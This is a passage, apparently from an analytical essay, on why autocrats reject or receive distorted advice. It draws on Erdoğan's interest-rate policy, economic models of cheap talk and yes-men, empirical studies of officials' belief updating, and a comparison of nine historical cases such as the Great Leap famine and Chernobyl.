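| March 2021 | Ağbal | 19 | 15.6 (February) | +3.4 | Gürkaynak and colleagues |
| December 2021 | Kavcıoğlu | 14 | 36 | −22 | Gürkaynak and colleagues |

By June 2023 the policy rate was 8.5 per cent and inflation was 38.2 per cent, more than seven times the official target of 5 per cent. Inflation had more than halved from its peak while the rate was low, but that alone does not confirm Erdoğan's view, because annual inflation compares prices with those of a year earlier and falls when a past jump in prices drops out of the comparison. Hafize Gaye Erkan, who succeeded Kavcıoğlu, credited the fall to stable exchange rates and commodity prices in *Recent economic and financial developments in Turkey*, a speech of July 2023.

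### The turn of 2023

After winning the election of May 2023, Erdoğan appointed Mehmet Şimşek as finance minister and Erkan as governor of the central bank. Şimşek said Turkey had "no choice but to return to rational ground", according to Turkish Minute. On 22 June the bank raised its rate from 8.5 to 15 per cent (Central Bank of Türkiye, *Press Release on Interest Rates (2023-22)*, 2023). The real rate was still about minus 23 per cent, so the bank had to follow with much larger rises.

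The central bank cut its policy rate from 38 to 37 per cent in January 2026, held it there after war broke out in Iran and energy prices rose, and cut it to 36 per cent on 22 October. September's inflation of 29.73 per cent was the first reading below 30 since November 2021, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye's Central Bank cuts policy rate by 100bps to 36 percent* (2026). Inflation then rose to 30.08 per cent in November, which left the policy rate about 6 points above it. That month the bank also raised its inflation forecast for the end of 2027 from 15 to 21 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Türkiye's annual inflation ticks up to 30.08 pct in Nov* (2026).

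The official figures may be too low. ENAG, an independent group of economists, put November's inflation at 44.57 per cent, according to Euronews' *Kasımda yıllık enflasyon* (2026). Even by the official figure, Turkey has the highest inflation in Europe.

This slow progress gives some support to doubts that interest rates alone can cure Turkish inflation. *Engineering Economy* (2026), a paper critical of economic orthodoxy, blames deeper problems such as dependence on imported energy and weak supply chains. But it also condemns the cuts of 2021–23 for setting off a cycle of depreciation and inflation. Savers who saw the bank break its promise in 2021 also had good reason to doubt its next one, and regaining their trust takes time.

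### Belief, elections and reserves

Erdoğan probably believed his theory. He pressed it on Çetinkaya in economic meetings as well as in speeches, and he had complained about high rates for about a decade before the cuts of 2021. He also lost support among business leaders and foreign investors by holding to it. Government debt can't explain why he pressed for low rates for so long, because it fell from about 40 per cent of GDP in 2010 to about 28 per cent in 2017, and the state could borrow easily.

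Elections explain the timing better. In 2021 the political scientist Henri Barkey noted that Erdoğan had to face voters by June 2023 and feared that high rates would cause a recession. He had reason to worry, since the rate rises of 2018 had led to a recession and his party had lost the mayoralty of Istanbul in 2019. Erdemir adds that Erdoğan's business allies, especially in property, depended on cheap credit. Rates rose about a month after the 2023 vote, when he no longer needed a boom. Barkey also described Erdoğan as surrounded by yes-men, with nobody daring to contradict him. This would have made it easier for him to dismiss the warnings, but he could still read them in independent newspapers.

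Shrinking reserves clearly drove the brief turn of November 2020, since Erdoğan acted within hours of the briefings. Pressure from lenders also played some part, because the briefings covered foreign funding. The same pressures probably mattered in 2023, as Şimşek's "no choice" suggests, but the evidence is less direct. Erdoğan said that Turkey had no problem with its banks. The 2023 turn also came so soon after the election that it is hard to tell whether the end of the campaign or the shortage of money mattered more.

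### His mind or his policy

On the flight home from Azerbaijan in June 2023, Erdoğan told reporters that he had accepted Şimşek's steps but that nobody should expect a serious change in his views. "I remain in the same position," he said, according to Daily Sabah. He could have been saving face, since admitting that two of the three governors he had dismissed had been right would have been embarrassing.

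His statement was also inconsistent with his theory that high interest rates cause inflation. According to Yetkin Report (2023), he presented his approval of Şimşek's plans as a sign that he was determined to bring inflation down to single digits, but by his theory those plans should have raised it. Erdoğan may have begun to doubt the theory, or he may have wanted investors to return badly enough to accept a policy he thought mistaken. Delegating the decision to Şimşek also gave him someone to blame if it failed.

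Erdoğan's earlier reversal supports the view that he changed his policy but not his beliefs. In November 2020 he had also promised to welcome higher rates and foreign investors, and four months later he dismissed Ağbal. The second reversal has lasted more than three years, despite continuing high inflation and a weak economy. He may therefore have learned that cutting rates drains the reserves, without accepting that it raises prices. By his own account, he took the fourth step, acting on the counsel, without the third, believing it.

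The next election will test how firm the change is. According to Fakti.bg's *Турция свали лихвата до 36% въпреки бавната дезинфлация* (2026), Şimşek promised in October 2026 that the government would keep fighting inflation during the election period. Erdoğan made no such promise in 2021, when he faced the same choice with a central bank governor who shared his views.

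## Why subordinates shade the truth: models and studies of many governments

Barkey thought that nobody around Erdoğan dared to contradict him. Officials also shade the truth for less dramatic reasons, several of which economists have modelled. Other researchers have compared many countries or run experiments on working politicians. They did not choose their cases because a ruler had ignored good advice, so their results are a better guide to ordinary governments than a list of famous disasters.

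### One official's choice

Suppose a provincial official knows that the harvest was poor. If he reports this honestly, there is an even chance that his superior will punish him, at a cost of 10 in whatever he values, such as pay, rank or safety. If he reports a good harvest, there is a one in ten chance that someone will find out, and the punishment will cost him 20. His expected costs are:

honest report: 0.5 × 10 = 5

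false report: 0.1 × 20 = 2

He lies, although the punishment for lying is twice as heavy. The table shows what would change his mind.

| What changes | Cost of honesty | Cost of lying | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | lie |
| The penalty for lying doubles to 40 | 5 | 4 | lie |
| Both penalties double | 10 | 4 | lie |
| The chance of discovery rises to 0.3 | 5 | 6 | report honestly |
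| The chance of punishment for bad news falls to 0.1 | 1 | 2 | report honestly |

If the ruler relied only on heavier penalties for lying, the penalty would have to exceed 50 to make the official honest. Inspections would make him honest if they caught more than one lie in four. A ruler who becomes harsher about everything makes the problem worse, because the official who saved 3 by lying now saves 6.

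Most people also dislike lying, and this can be enough to keep an official honest under a mild superior but not under a harsh one. Suppose his superior's penalty is 5 for honesty and 2 for lying, and his conscience makes lying worse by 2. He still lies, because the total for lying is 4. If his superior halves both penalties, the total is 2.5 for honesty and 3 for lying, so he tells the truth.

An official who reports an honest figure is more likely to be punished when neighbouring provinces claim record crops, as they did in Mao's Great Leap Forward, because the honest figure stands out. Reports also usually pass through several levels of officials. If each of five officials passes a figure on accurately four times out of five, the ruler receives the true figure only about a third of the time.

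### Advice from someone with different aims

An adviser may have reason to be vague even if nobody would punish him. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an adviser who knows something that the decision-maker does not and wants a somewhat different decision. Lying costs him nothing, and the decision-maker cannot check what he says. Economists call this cheap talk. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* sets out a simple version, in which θ is the fact the adviser knows, a is the action the ruler takes, and b is the adviser's bias:

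ruler's payoff = −(θ − a)²

adviser's payoff = −(θ + b − a)²

The ruler does best when his action matches the fact, and the adviser does best when the action is higher by b.

Suppose, for example, that a governor knows how many tonnes of grain his province lacks, while the ruler knows only that the shortage is between 0 and 100 tonnes, with every figure equally likely. The ruler wants to send exactly the amount needed, but the governor wants 10 tonnes more. If the ruler trusted exact figures, the governor would add 10 to each one. The ruler would expect this and subtract 10, so the governor would add 20, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

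The governor can still give rough information by saying whether the shortage is small (under 30 tonnes) or large. The ruler then sends the average for that range, 15 tonnes for a small shortage or 65 for a large one. A governor who is short of exactly 30 tonnes wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. One with a smaller shortage prefers 15 and one with a larger shortage prefers 65, so neither has a reason to lie about the range.

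For a bias of b tonnes, the dividing line between "small" and "large" is at 50 − 2b. The governor could use three categories with a bias of 5 tonnes and five with a bias of 2. With a bias of 25 or more, the ruler learns nothing from him. Dilmé (2018) calls this link between a large bias and coarse communication an important insight of the model.

On average, the ruler is not fooled. He sends 15 tonnes 30 per cent of the time and 65 tonnes 70 per cent of the time, which averages 50, matching the average shortage. But both men lose, because a province short of 95 tonnes gets only 65. The governor would do better overall if he could commit to honesty in advance, but the ruler has no reason to believe such a promise.

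Real advisers usually have something to lose by lying. In another family of models, advisers can hide evidence but cannot fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and this family as two ends of a continuum. A governor whose figures an inspector might check falls between them, so the ruler can learn more from him than the cheap talk model suggests.

### Yes-men

An official may shade his report even when he and the ruler want the same thing. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed this for firms in which a supervisor judges workers subjectively. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model with a boss who has a rough estimate of an unknown number and a worker who can get a better estimate by working harder. If nobody will ever learn more about the number, the boss can judge the worker's effort only by how close the worker's answer is to the boss's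 own estimate.

Suppose that X is a province's harvest. The ruler believes it was 100,000 tonnes, and the official's own survey suggests 70,000. If the official has some idea of what the ruler thinks, he moves his answer towards it:

report = S + w × (his guess at B − S)

Here w is the weight the subordinate gives to pleasing the ruler. If he guesses B correctly and w is one half, he reports 85,000, halfway between 70,000 and 100,000. The ruler may take this as partial confirmation of his own view, although the subordinate moved the figure toward that view only to please him.

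The ruler offered a reward to get the official to survey the fields carefully, not to be flattered. Prendergast found that firms may do better without incentive pay, because workers then stay honest, though they have less reason to work hard. He also expected the desire to conform to lead to more centralised decisions. A ruler can avoid the trade-off between honesty and effort by hiding his own opinion until he has heard the report, or by waiting until someone has weighed the grain and then rewarding accuracy. Waiting does not help with a question such as how much a different farming system would have produced, because nobody can observe the answer.

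### The dictator's dilemma

In 1998 the economist Ronald Wintrobe applied a similar argument to a ruler's knowledge of his own people. Repression silences critics, so the ruler cannot tell how much discontent there is, which makes him less secure. Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma. According to The Independent Review (1999), he assumed dictators want some mixture of power and personal consumption, and either goal would give them a reason to find out about plots and uprisings.

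Suppose a ruler loses 10 from a crackdown and 100 from an uprising that catches him unprepared, and the chance of an uprising is 20 per cent. If he knew when one was coming, he would crack down only then and lose 2 on average. Because he does not know, his best choice is to crack down every time and lose 10, which is 8 more.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned Wintrobe's argument into a formal model. In the version published in 2025, heavy repression leaves the ruler's opponents unsure of his popularity too. This complicates the dilemma, because people who cannot tell whether others would join them have less reason to rebel. A ruler may therefore gain from this uncertainty even though he shares it.

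### Loyal ministers and able ones

Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and their Viziers*, explain why a ruler might choose poor advisers on purpose. A vizier was a chief minister in Muslim states, but they use the word for any powerful subordinate. An able vizier is better at judging which plotters are likely to succeed, which makes him more dangerous to the ruler.

In a simple example, half the plotters who approach the vizier have an 80 per cent chance of overthrowing the ruler, and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. The vizier gains 100 if he joins a successful plot and loses 100 if the plot fails. An able vizier can tell strong plots from weak ones. He expects to gain 60 by joining a strong plot and to lose 80 by joining a weak one, so he betrays the ruler when the danger is greatest. A mediocre vizier cannot tell them apart, so he gives every plot a 45 per cent chance. He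 expects to lose 10 by joining, so he stays loyal.

Egorov and Sonin concluded that weak and vulnerable rulers are especially likely to give up competence for loyalty. Threats do not solve the problem, because a ruler can punish a traitor only if he survives the plot. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, a 2013 Moscow Times column about the paper, one of the paper's co-authors called it a "toy model", useful for showing roughly how things work but not for precise forecasts. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) modelled the same preference for incompetent subordinates by considering their other options. An able minister can more easily find a place under the next ruler, so he has less to lose if the present one falls.

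An insecure ruler may therefore hear bad advice even if nobody lies to him, because he has filled his government with people who know less.

### Growth figures and lights at night

These models show why officials might distort information, but not how often they do. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, measured one kind of distortion by comparing official economic growth with satellite readings of light at night. Lights grow brighter as an economy grows, and governments cannot easily falsify the readings.

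Martinez first estimated how much growth democracies reported for a given increase in light. Autocracies reported more growth for the same increase, and he estimated that they overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. If an autocracy's economy grew by 4 per cent a year, its government would report 5.4 per cent. After ten years the economy would be 48 per cent larger, but the official figures would show 69 per cent.

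The gap remained after Martinez allowed for many differences between autocracies and democracies that might innocently explain it, such as those in industry, cities and electricity supply. The exaggeration was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, which is hard to explain innocently. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), lists years of low growth and the run-up to elections among those times. In an interview, Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he said that the excess was concentrated in public investment and government consumption. He found no such excess in trade figures, which other countries can check against their own. This is what we would expect from the official's choice above, since a higher chance of discovery discourages lying.

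Martinez's results cannot show whether the rulers were deceived or deceived others. Some rulers probably know that their figures are unreliable. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* mentions that the Chinese premier Li Keqiang allegedly admitted that China's were. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether rulers take advice, but they do show that honest figures are scarcer in autocracies.

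### Wars started by unchecked leaders

The political scientist Jessica Weeks studied whether anyone inside a dictatorship can restrain its leader. She sorted dictatorships into four types, which Williams, in *Checks and Balances*, sets out in a course text:

| | Civilian government | Military government |
|---|---|---|
| An elite can hold the leader to account | Machine | Junta |
| The leader has few checks on him | Boss | Strongman |

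Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) argued that civilian elites are more sceptical of using force than military officers are, and that personal dictators face no domestic audience that can restrain them. It found that regimes with unchecked leaders started more conflicts than civilian regimes whose elites could check the leader. Williams notes that some autocracies constrain their leaders as effectively as democracies do, so having people who can refuse the leader may matter more than whether voters chose him. Weeks's later book, *Dictators at War and Peace*, added that some regimes are more likely than others to win the wars they start, and that some leaders can survive all but the most serious defeats. A leader who keeps his post after a failed war has less reason to listen to the people who warned him about it.

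Military governments are harder to assess because they tend to arise in countries that already have hostile neighbours, so some of their conflicts may come from geography rather than from the type of government.

Weeks did not measure the advice that leaders received. Radtke came closer in *War is Bad Advice*, slides for a doctoral thesis, by collecting data on 2,052 defence ministers. Radtke reported that personal dictators were more likely to have cronies or frightened men as advisers, and that countries with such advisers were more likely to experience conflict. These findings fit the models well, but they are preliminary. An aggressive ruler might also both frighten his ministers and start wars, whatever they advised.

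### Leaders who died in office

It is hard to tell how much a leader affects his country's economy, because a bad economy can also bring a leader down. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from causes such as heart attacks and plane crashes, which slow growth does not usually cause. If leaders did not matter, growth should not change unusually around the time of these deaths.

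Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* describes a study by two economists of 1,108 leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 65 died in office of natural causes and 12 in accidents. Economic growth changed after leaders died, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, and the effect was strongest in autocracies where leaders had few constraints on their power. The result for democracies is less certain because the sample included only 22 democratic leaders, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

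This is good evidence that an unchecked ruler's own decisions matter, since the cases were determined by chance. It does not establish that such rulers are worse at taking advice. Some may have rejected good advice and others bad advice, and a ruler who always followed his advisers could still affect growth by choosing different ones. But the result implies that more depends on an autocrat's willingness to listen, since fewer people can correct him when he is wrong.

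### Brazilian mayors

Experiments can test more directly whether officials are willing to take advice, because researchers control what the officials learn. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with an association of Brazilian municipalities. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have considerable personal power over local policy, a little like heads of state.

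In the first experiment, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered them the result of a real trial. The officials were willing to give up 45 of their 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States to learn it, which the researchers valued at about $36. Those who saw the result combined it with what they already believed:

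new belief = (1 − π) × old belief + π × trial result

On average π, the weight officials gave to a trial's result over their own prior estimate, was about one third. An official who expected an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations, and then learned that a trial had found 0.1, would lower the estimate to about 0.3. Officials gave more weight to larger trials, and they did not respond differently to good and bad news.

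Individual officials differed widely from this average. About 28 per cent did not change their estimate, 15 per cent moved in the wrong direction and 13 per cent overreacted. Some of this may be rounding, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1.

The second experiment tested whether information changed policy. The researchers studied 1,818 municipalities whose mayors were attending a conference and randomly invited 881 of the mayors to a 45-minute session on trials showing that letters reminding people to pay their taxes were effective. Of those invited, 37.9 per cent came. Between 15 and 24 months later, about 32 per cent of the municipalities in the comparison group were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the probability of sending them by 10 percentage points. Since most of the invited mayors stayed away, the invitation raised it by only about 4 points.

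These mayors were fairly willing to take advice, and some had lacked only the information. But the letters were cheap, brought in money and did not contradict anyone's doctrine, so the experiment is weak evidence about how a leader would respond to being told that his main policy had failed.

### Danish councillors

In another experiment, researchers gave politicians evidence that did conflict with their beliefs. In November 2014 they emailed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 replied. Danish politicians disagree about whether public or private organisations should provide public services. The researchers first measured each councillor's view on this, then showed them invented figures on how many parents were satisfied with two schools. One school satisfied 84 per cent of parents and the other 75 per cent, but the councillors saw only raw numbers and had to work out which school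 did better.

If the better school satisfies 168 of 200 parents, for example, and the worse one 75 of 100, the better school has more dissatisfied parents, 32 compared with 25. Someone who wants the worse school to win can easily look only at those two counts.

When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. When the schools were labelled "public" and "private", councillors' answers depended on their views. Across four versions of the test, which covered schools and road maintenance, 84 to 98 per cent of the councillors who most favoured the side that had done better answered correctly. Only 38 to 61 per cent of those most opposed to it did, though they had the same figures and evidently the same ability to read them.

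A third test gave the councillors one, three or five sets of figures about rehabilitation after injury, all favouring the same provider. Where the private provider did better, the gap between the two political sides grew from 28 to 50 percentage points as the evidence increased, although the researchers had expected more evidence to reduce the bias. The extra figures mostly helped councillors who already agreed with them. This finding is less secure than the main one, because the increase was not statistically significant where the public provider did better.

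A councillor with experience of private schools might reasonably have doubted one set of figures, but the researchers had asked councillors to use only the figures shown. Little depended on the answers, so councillors might take more care over a real decision. A separate sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a bias similar to the councillors'.

Christensen and Moynihan later asked people to justify their reading of such figures. This reduced the bias among voters, but politicians resisted it. They suspect the job itself makes politicians resistant, because the request worked well on voters with a strong interest in politics.

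### How policymakers handle uncertain evidence

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether people who work on development policy learn from evidence as much as they should. At World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, they surveyed 162 of 526 eligible participants, a mix of government officials, aid agency staff and researchers. Each participant estimated the probabilities of a range of possible effects for a programme, then saw results from trials and estimated them again. The two economists varied the effect size and the width of the confidence interval, which indicates how uncertain a result is.

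The standard for comparison is Bayes' rule, which gives a new result more weight when the old belief is uncertain and the result is precise:

weight on new result = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of new result)

If a prior belief and a new result are equally uncertain, the new result should get a weight of one half. If its variance is three times as large, it should get a quarter. The participants did not distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results. They also changed their minds more when a result was better than they expected than when it was worse, which Hjort and colleagues had not found among Brazilian officials. Vivalt and Coville calculated that these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than the evidence justified. Participants' 95 per cent confidence ranges were also 31 per cent narrower than they should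 have been.

Government officials initially expected more of the programmes than researchers did and were more certain of their expectations, although they knew less about the programmes. But the two groups had similar biases when they saw new evidence, which suggests that officials were overconfident partly because of what they had previously seen and heard, rather than because they were unusually stubborn.

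Participants also came closer to Bayes' rule when they learned how many people a trial had included than when they saw an equivalent confidence interval.

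## Distorted or rejected: comparing the nine cases

In eight of the nine cases, accurate information reached the ruler at least once while he could still have used it. The exception is Chernobyl, where nobody told Gorbachev about the fault in the control rods until after the explosion. In five of those eight cases the ruler did not believe what he heard, and in two he believed much of it and kept his policy anyway. In the eighth, Stalin hid the 1937 census, whether or not he believed it.

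The table compares the nine cases at the four steps from fact to decision (knowing, telling, believing and acting). "Disputed" marks entries on which historians disagree.

| Case | Step that failed | Ideology or interest | Fate of the advisers | Reversal | Cause of the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet genetics | Third | Mainly ideology (disputed) | Death in prison for Vavilov, execution or dismissal for many others | 1964–65, by successors | Khrushchev's fall |
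| Census of 1937 | Suppression, perhaps after disbelief (disputed) | Interest | Execution of Kraval | 1990, under Gorbachev | Relaxed censorship |
| German attack, 1941 | Third | Neither, mainly a wrong forecast (disputed) | Dismissal and later execution of Proskurov | A late alert, by Stalin | Last-minute warnings |
| Hitler's war in the east | First in 1941, third at Stalingrad (disputed) | Ideology in 1941, reputation at Stalingrad | Dismissal of Brauchitsch and Halder | None | None |
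| Great Leap famine | Fourth before July 1959, second afterwards (disputed) | Both (disputed) | Purge of Peng | 1960–61, by Mao | Mass deaths and lack of grain |
| Household farming | Fourth | Ideology | Removal of Zeng, abolition of Deng Zihui's department | 1979–82, by successors | Mao's death, poverty, good harvests (credit disputed) |
| Chernobyl | Second | Interest, mainly the designers' | Reportedly at least one dismissal | 1986 for reactor safety, later for secrecy | The explosion; for secrecy, wider reforms (disputed) |
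| AIDS in South Africa | Third | Ideology, in a loose sense | Public attacks, no arrests | 2002–03, under Mbeki | Courts, campaigners and the cabinet |
| Turkish interest rates | Third | Ideology, with elections affecting the timing (disputed) | Dismissal of Çetinkaya and Ağbal | Briefly in 2020, again in 2023 | Shrinking reserves, the end of an election (disputed) |

Historians disagree most about the famine. According to China Law & Policy's *Book Review*, Dikötter argues that China's top leaders knew exactly what was happening in the villages. The Peking Duck, a blog about China, carries a defence of Yang Jisheng's view that the famine came from a system of government based on controlling ideology and information. Dikötter's account fits the months before July 1959, and Yang's fits the winter that followed.

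The table puts Hitler's 1941 failure at the first step because his generals were badly informed too. HistoryNet describes a high command full of feuds, poor intelligence and confused strategy. A minority of historians think Germany would have won if Hitler had sent his tanks on to Moscow that August, which would mean he rejected good advice in 1941 as well as at Stalingrad. But the tank divisions were worn out, which is strong evidence against this view.

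The entries on ideology and interest are the least certain, because the two usually favored the same decision. The most useful evidence comes from times when they conflicted, as when Erdoğan's theory lost him business support. Mao put the need for grain above his doctrine only during the emergency of 1961. No doctrine required Stalin to claim a population of 168 million, but he had an interest in defending the figure because he had announced it himself.

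### Would an honest adviser have changed the decision?

If each ruler had had one more adviser, who knew everything the best-informed people in the country knew, reported it accurately, and was safe from punishment by the ruler, that adviser would probably have made a difference at Chernobyl. It is unclear whether he would have made a difference in the German attack of 1941 or the Great Leap famine, and he probably would not have in the other six cases. These judgements can't be tested, and they rest mainly on how each ruler treated the honest advice he did receive. The selection of cases also favours rulers who would have ignored such an adviser, because a ruler who listens to his first honest adviser may avoid the disaster that would have made his case famous.

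The remedy at Chernobyl was simple, and Gorbachev had no personal stake in the reactor design, which others had chosen. *Reasons and scale of the accident*, the Chornobyl NPP's own history, says that plans to upgrade the reactors already existed but that the industry carried them out very slowly or not at all. A leader who understood the fault could have hurried them. Telling the operators why the number of rods mattered might even have been enough. Dyatlov explained in *Nuclear Engineering International* that the plant already required the chief engineer's permission to run with fewer than 26 control rods in the core.

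The adviser would have had to overcome the reactor's good reputation. According to a record published by the National Security Archive, Legasov told the Politburo in July 1986 that scientists meeting in Finland that March had compared the world's reactors by their actual performance. He said they had ranked the Leningrad station, which used the same design as Chernobyl, third.

In 1941, an intelligence chief who did not fear Stalin would have passed on the reports that Golikov withheld or altered, and might have persuaded Stalin to order a quiet alert sooner. But without access to Hitler's plan, even an honest summary would have been uncertain, and Stalin would still have feared provoking Germany.

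Whether counsel was rejected or distorted during the famine depends on the date. Protecting Peng from punishment at Lushan would probably not have stopped Mao from reviving the Leap, because Mao already knew about the hunger. But if someone had given him the report on Xinyang the following winter, in January 1960 instead of October, the retreat might have come months earlier, although his concern about deaths that spring achieved little.

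The six likely refusals are easier to judge because each ruler had something close to the honest adviser already:

- Mao objected to household farming on grounds of doctrine, which more harvest figures would not have answered.
- Stalin already had Kraval's accurate census, so a further adviser would have given him one more true figure to hide.
- Khrushchev heard about Lysenko from the physicists who built his nuclear weapons, whom he could hardly afford to punish. He kept Lysenko as his adviser for nine more years.
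- Hitler still refused to give up Stalingrad in December 1942, when he could compare the airlift's results with what the army there needed.
- Mbeki could not arrest the thousands of scientists who contradicted him. They were not entirely safe, since the Mail & Guardian reported a hunt for whoever had leaked figures on AIDS deaths and growing pressure on scientists to conform. But he heard their evidence in full and did not accept it.
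- Erdoğan's central bank refused him a rate cut in 2019, and he dismissed the governor. He kept supporting cuts in late 2021 while anyone could see the lira falling.

Two of these answers are less certain than the rest. Soyfer (2001) writes in *The consequences of political dictatorship for Russian science* that Lysenko began to falsify his results to convince the government, so honest trials in the early 1930s might have exposed him before Stalin was committed to him. But when Lysenko himself reported in 1947 that the branched wheat had failed, Stalin blamed the location.

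Erdoğan's case is the hardest to classify. In November 2020 he changed course within hours of hearing about the central bank's reserves. A governor he could not dismiss could also have kept rates high without persuading him, but through legal authority rather than advice.

### A rule for when a ruler persists

A simple rule helps to explain why accurate information so often made little difference. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms for a real ruler. He keeps a policy as long as:

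chance of failure × cost of failure to him < value of the policy to him + cost of backing down

The harms of backing down include embarrassment, the loss of allies who benefited from the policy, and a boost to any rival who opposed it. Suppose a ruler values the policy at 20 and the harm from backing down at 30, for a total of 50. If the harm from failure is 60, he gives up the policy only when he thinks the chance of failure is above 83 per cent (50 ÷ 60 = 0.83). If the harm from failure is 200, he gives it up when he thinks the chance is above 25 per cent.

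Now suppose he thinks failure is 30 per cent likely, and an adviser convinces him it is 80 per cent likely. The table shows what he does before and after.

| Cost of failure to the ruler | Chance of failure that would move him | At 30 per cent | At 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | none | keeps the policy | keeps the policy |
| 60 | above 83 per cent | keeps the policy | keeps the policy |
| 100 | above 50 per cent | keeps the policy | gives it up |
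| 200 | above 25 per cent | gives it up | gives it up |

The adviser changes the decision only in the third row. In the first row the ruler would persist even if certain of failure, because he loses 40 by failing and 50 by giving up. In the last row he would stop even without advice.

Better information about whether a policy works changes only the first term, the chance of failure. It does not change how much the ruler values the policy, what he would lose by backing down, or how much of the damage he would suffer himself. A famine in Sichuan harmed Mao far less than it harmed the people there. News of a threat to the ruler's own position is an exception, because it raises his estimate of how much failure would hurt him. Erdoğan's briefings of November 2020 included news of this kind.

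A ruler who only partly trusts his adviser changes his estimate even less. Suppose he moves a third of the way from his own estimate to the adviser's, about the weight Brazilian officials gave to research in an experiment. He then puts the chance of failure at 47 per cent instead of 80, and even the ruler in the third row keeps the policy. The rule therefore separates rulers whom the advice did not convince from those who believed it and rejected it anyway. Mbeki probably never raised his estimate enough to change course, whereas Mao in 1962 accepted that the contracts were working and still ended them.

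Delay can make an adviser's job harder. By 1960, admitting that the Great Leap Forward had failed meant admitting responsibility for millions of deaths. If the harm to a ruler from backing down rises from 30 to 70 while the harm from failure stays at 100, the chance of failure needed to change the ruler's mind rises from 50 to 90 per cent. The evidence against a bad policy usually improves with time, but the ruler may also need stronger evidence to back down.

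Anyone can make the rule fit any past decision by choosing suitable values, and few rulers calculate this way. The rule is more useful for working out what an adviser could change than for predicting what a ruler will do.

### How rejection leads to distortion

When a ruler punishes someone for an accurate warning, other officials who hear about it soften their reports. The ruler then hears less bad news and becomes more confident in his policy. The next honest report contradicts more of what he has heard, so he has more reason to doubt it and to suspect the person who sent it.

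After Mao purged his critics in 1959, officials returned to their provinces in an atmosphere of terror and pursued his policies even harder, according to ChinaFile's *Who Killed More*. By that winter, Mao was receiving false reports.

The fear also led Soviet breeders to credit Lysenko for their own work. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a student of Vavilov, had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. At the August 1948 session he said he had based this work on Lysenko's theory. Borinskaya and colleagues conclude that leading breeders kept relying on Vavilov's science while pretending to use Lysenko's methods. To anyone judging by results, the best new wheat would therefore have seemed to support Lysenko.

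The effect spread to other sciences. At official sessions in 1950, speakers praised Gevork Bosh'ian, who claimed to have shown that viruses turn into bacteria. The biologist Iurii Polianskii, whom Lysenko had attacked, recalled in 1987 that people had feared for themselves less than they feared breaking under torture and incriminating their friends. An adviser in Stalin's Soviet Union would have needed protection for his colleagues as well as himself to speak freely.

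Soviet statisticians kept distorting their figures long after the government stopped executing statisticians. In the 1970s the official yearbook repeated the same sentence year after year, saying that only 3.2 per cent of newborns died before the age of five. According to Tolts, the unpublished infant mortality rate rose from 26.4 per thousand in 1973 to 31.4 in 1976. At the 1976 rate, 3.14 per cent of babies died in their first year, so the published figure left almost no room for deaths at ages one to four.

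Distortion also makes rejection more reasonable. Stalin had taught his intelligence officers to be careful about what they reported, so he had to guess which reports reflected what they knew.

A new ruler can inherit a system that suppresses unwelcome advice. Officials had silenced Dollezhal, the reactor's chief designer, six years before Gorbachev came to power. The engineers who measured the control rod fault in 1983 worked in an industry where even the most senior designer could not speak freely, although the surviving records do not show that this is why they kept quiet.

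The cycle was much weaker in South Africa and Turkey, where newspapers, courts or published statistics kept contradicting the leader. Erdoğan's dismissals changed the advice he received, but largely because he could appoint a central bank governor, Kavcıoğlu, who already agreed with him and had no need to distort his own views.

### What the reversals had in common

Eight of the nine cases ended in a reversal of some kind, though Stalin's alert of June 1941 came too late to help. Usually someone else had taken power, or events had made the policy too damaging to continue. The original critics' arguments played a much smaller part.

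Stalin never withdrew his support for Lysenko's doctrine, and Mao never accepted household farming. Gregory and Zhou observe that serious reform in both China and the Soviet Union began only after leaders who abhorred it had gone. A successor loses little or nothing by admitting that the old policy was a mistake. Under the persistence rule, a ruler who values the policy at 20, would lose 60 from its failure and loses nothing by backing down gives it up once the chance of failure exceeds 33 per cent, instead of 83.

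A successor may still keep the policy, as when Khrushchev denounced Stalin but restored Lysenko's influence. According to the publisher's page for the book by Teiwes and Sun, Deng Xiaoping was as committed to collective farming in early 1980 as Hua Guofeng. In China, the change of ruler mattered partly because it made provincial trials of household contracts less dangerous. Zhao Shukai, in *Pluralism powered China's rural reform*, argues that China had always had officials who wanted reform, but that they could act only when relations among the top leaders and the limits of doctrine became more open. This would explain why similar harvest results led to a ban on household contracts in 1962 but to their adoption as national policy in 1982. Gaofeng Meng likewise describes the change as neither purely bottom-up nor purely top-down.

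Rulers who stayed in power usually changed policy under pressure but kept their opinions. Mao retreated in 1960–61 after mass deaths and a grain shortage, but he ended household contracts a year later. Kubilay (2024) writes that Turkey's low-interest-rate policy became unsustainable in the run-up to the May 2023 elections. Erdoğan did not allow interest rates to rise until he had won.

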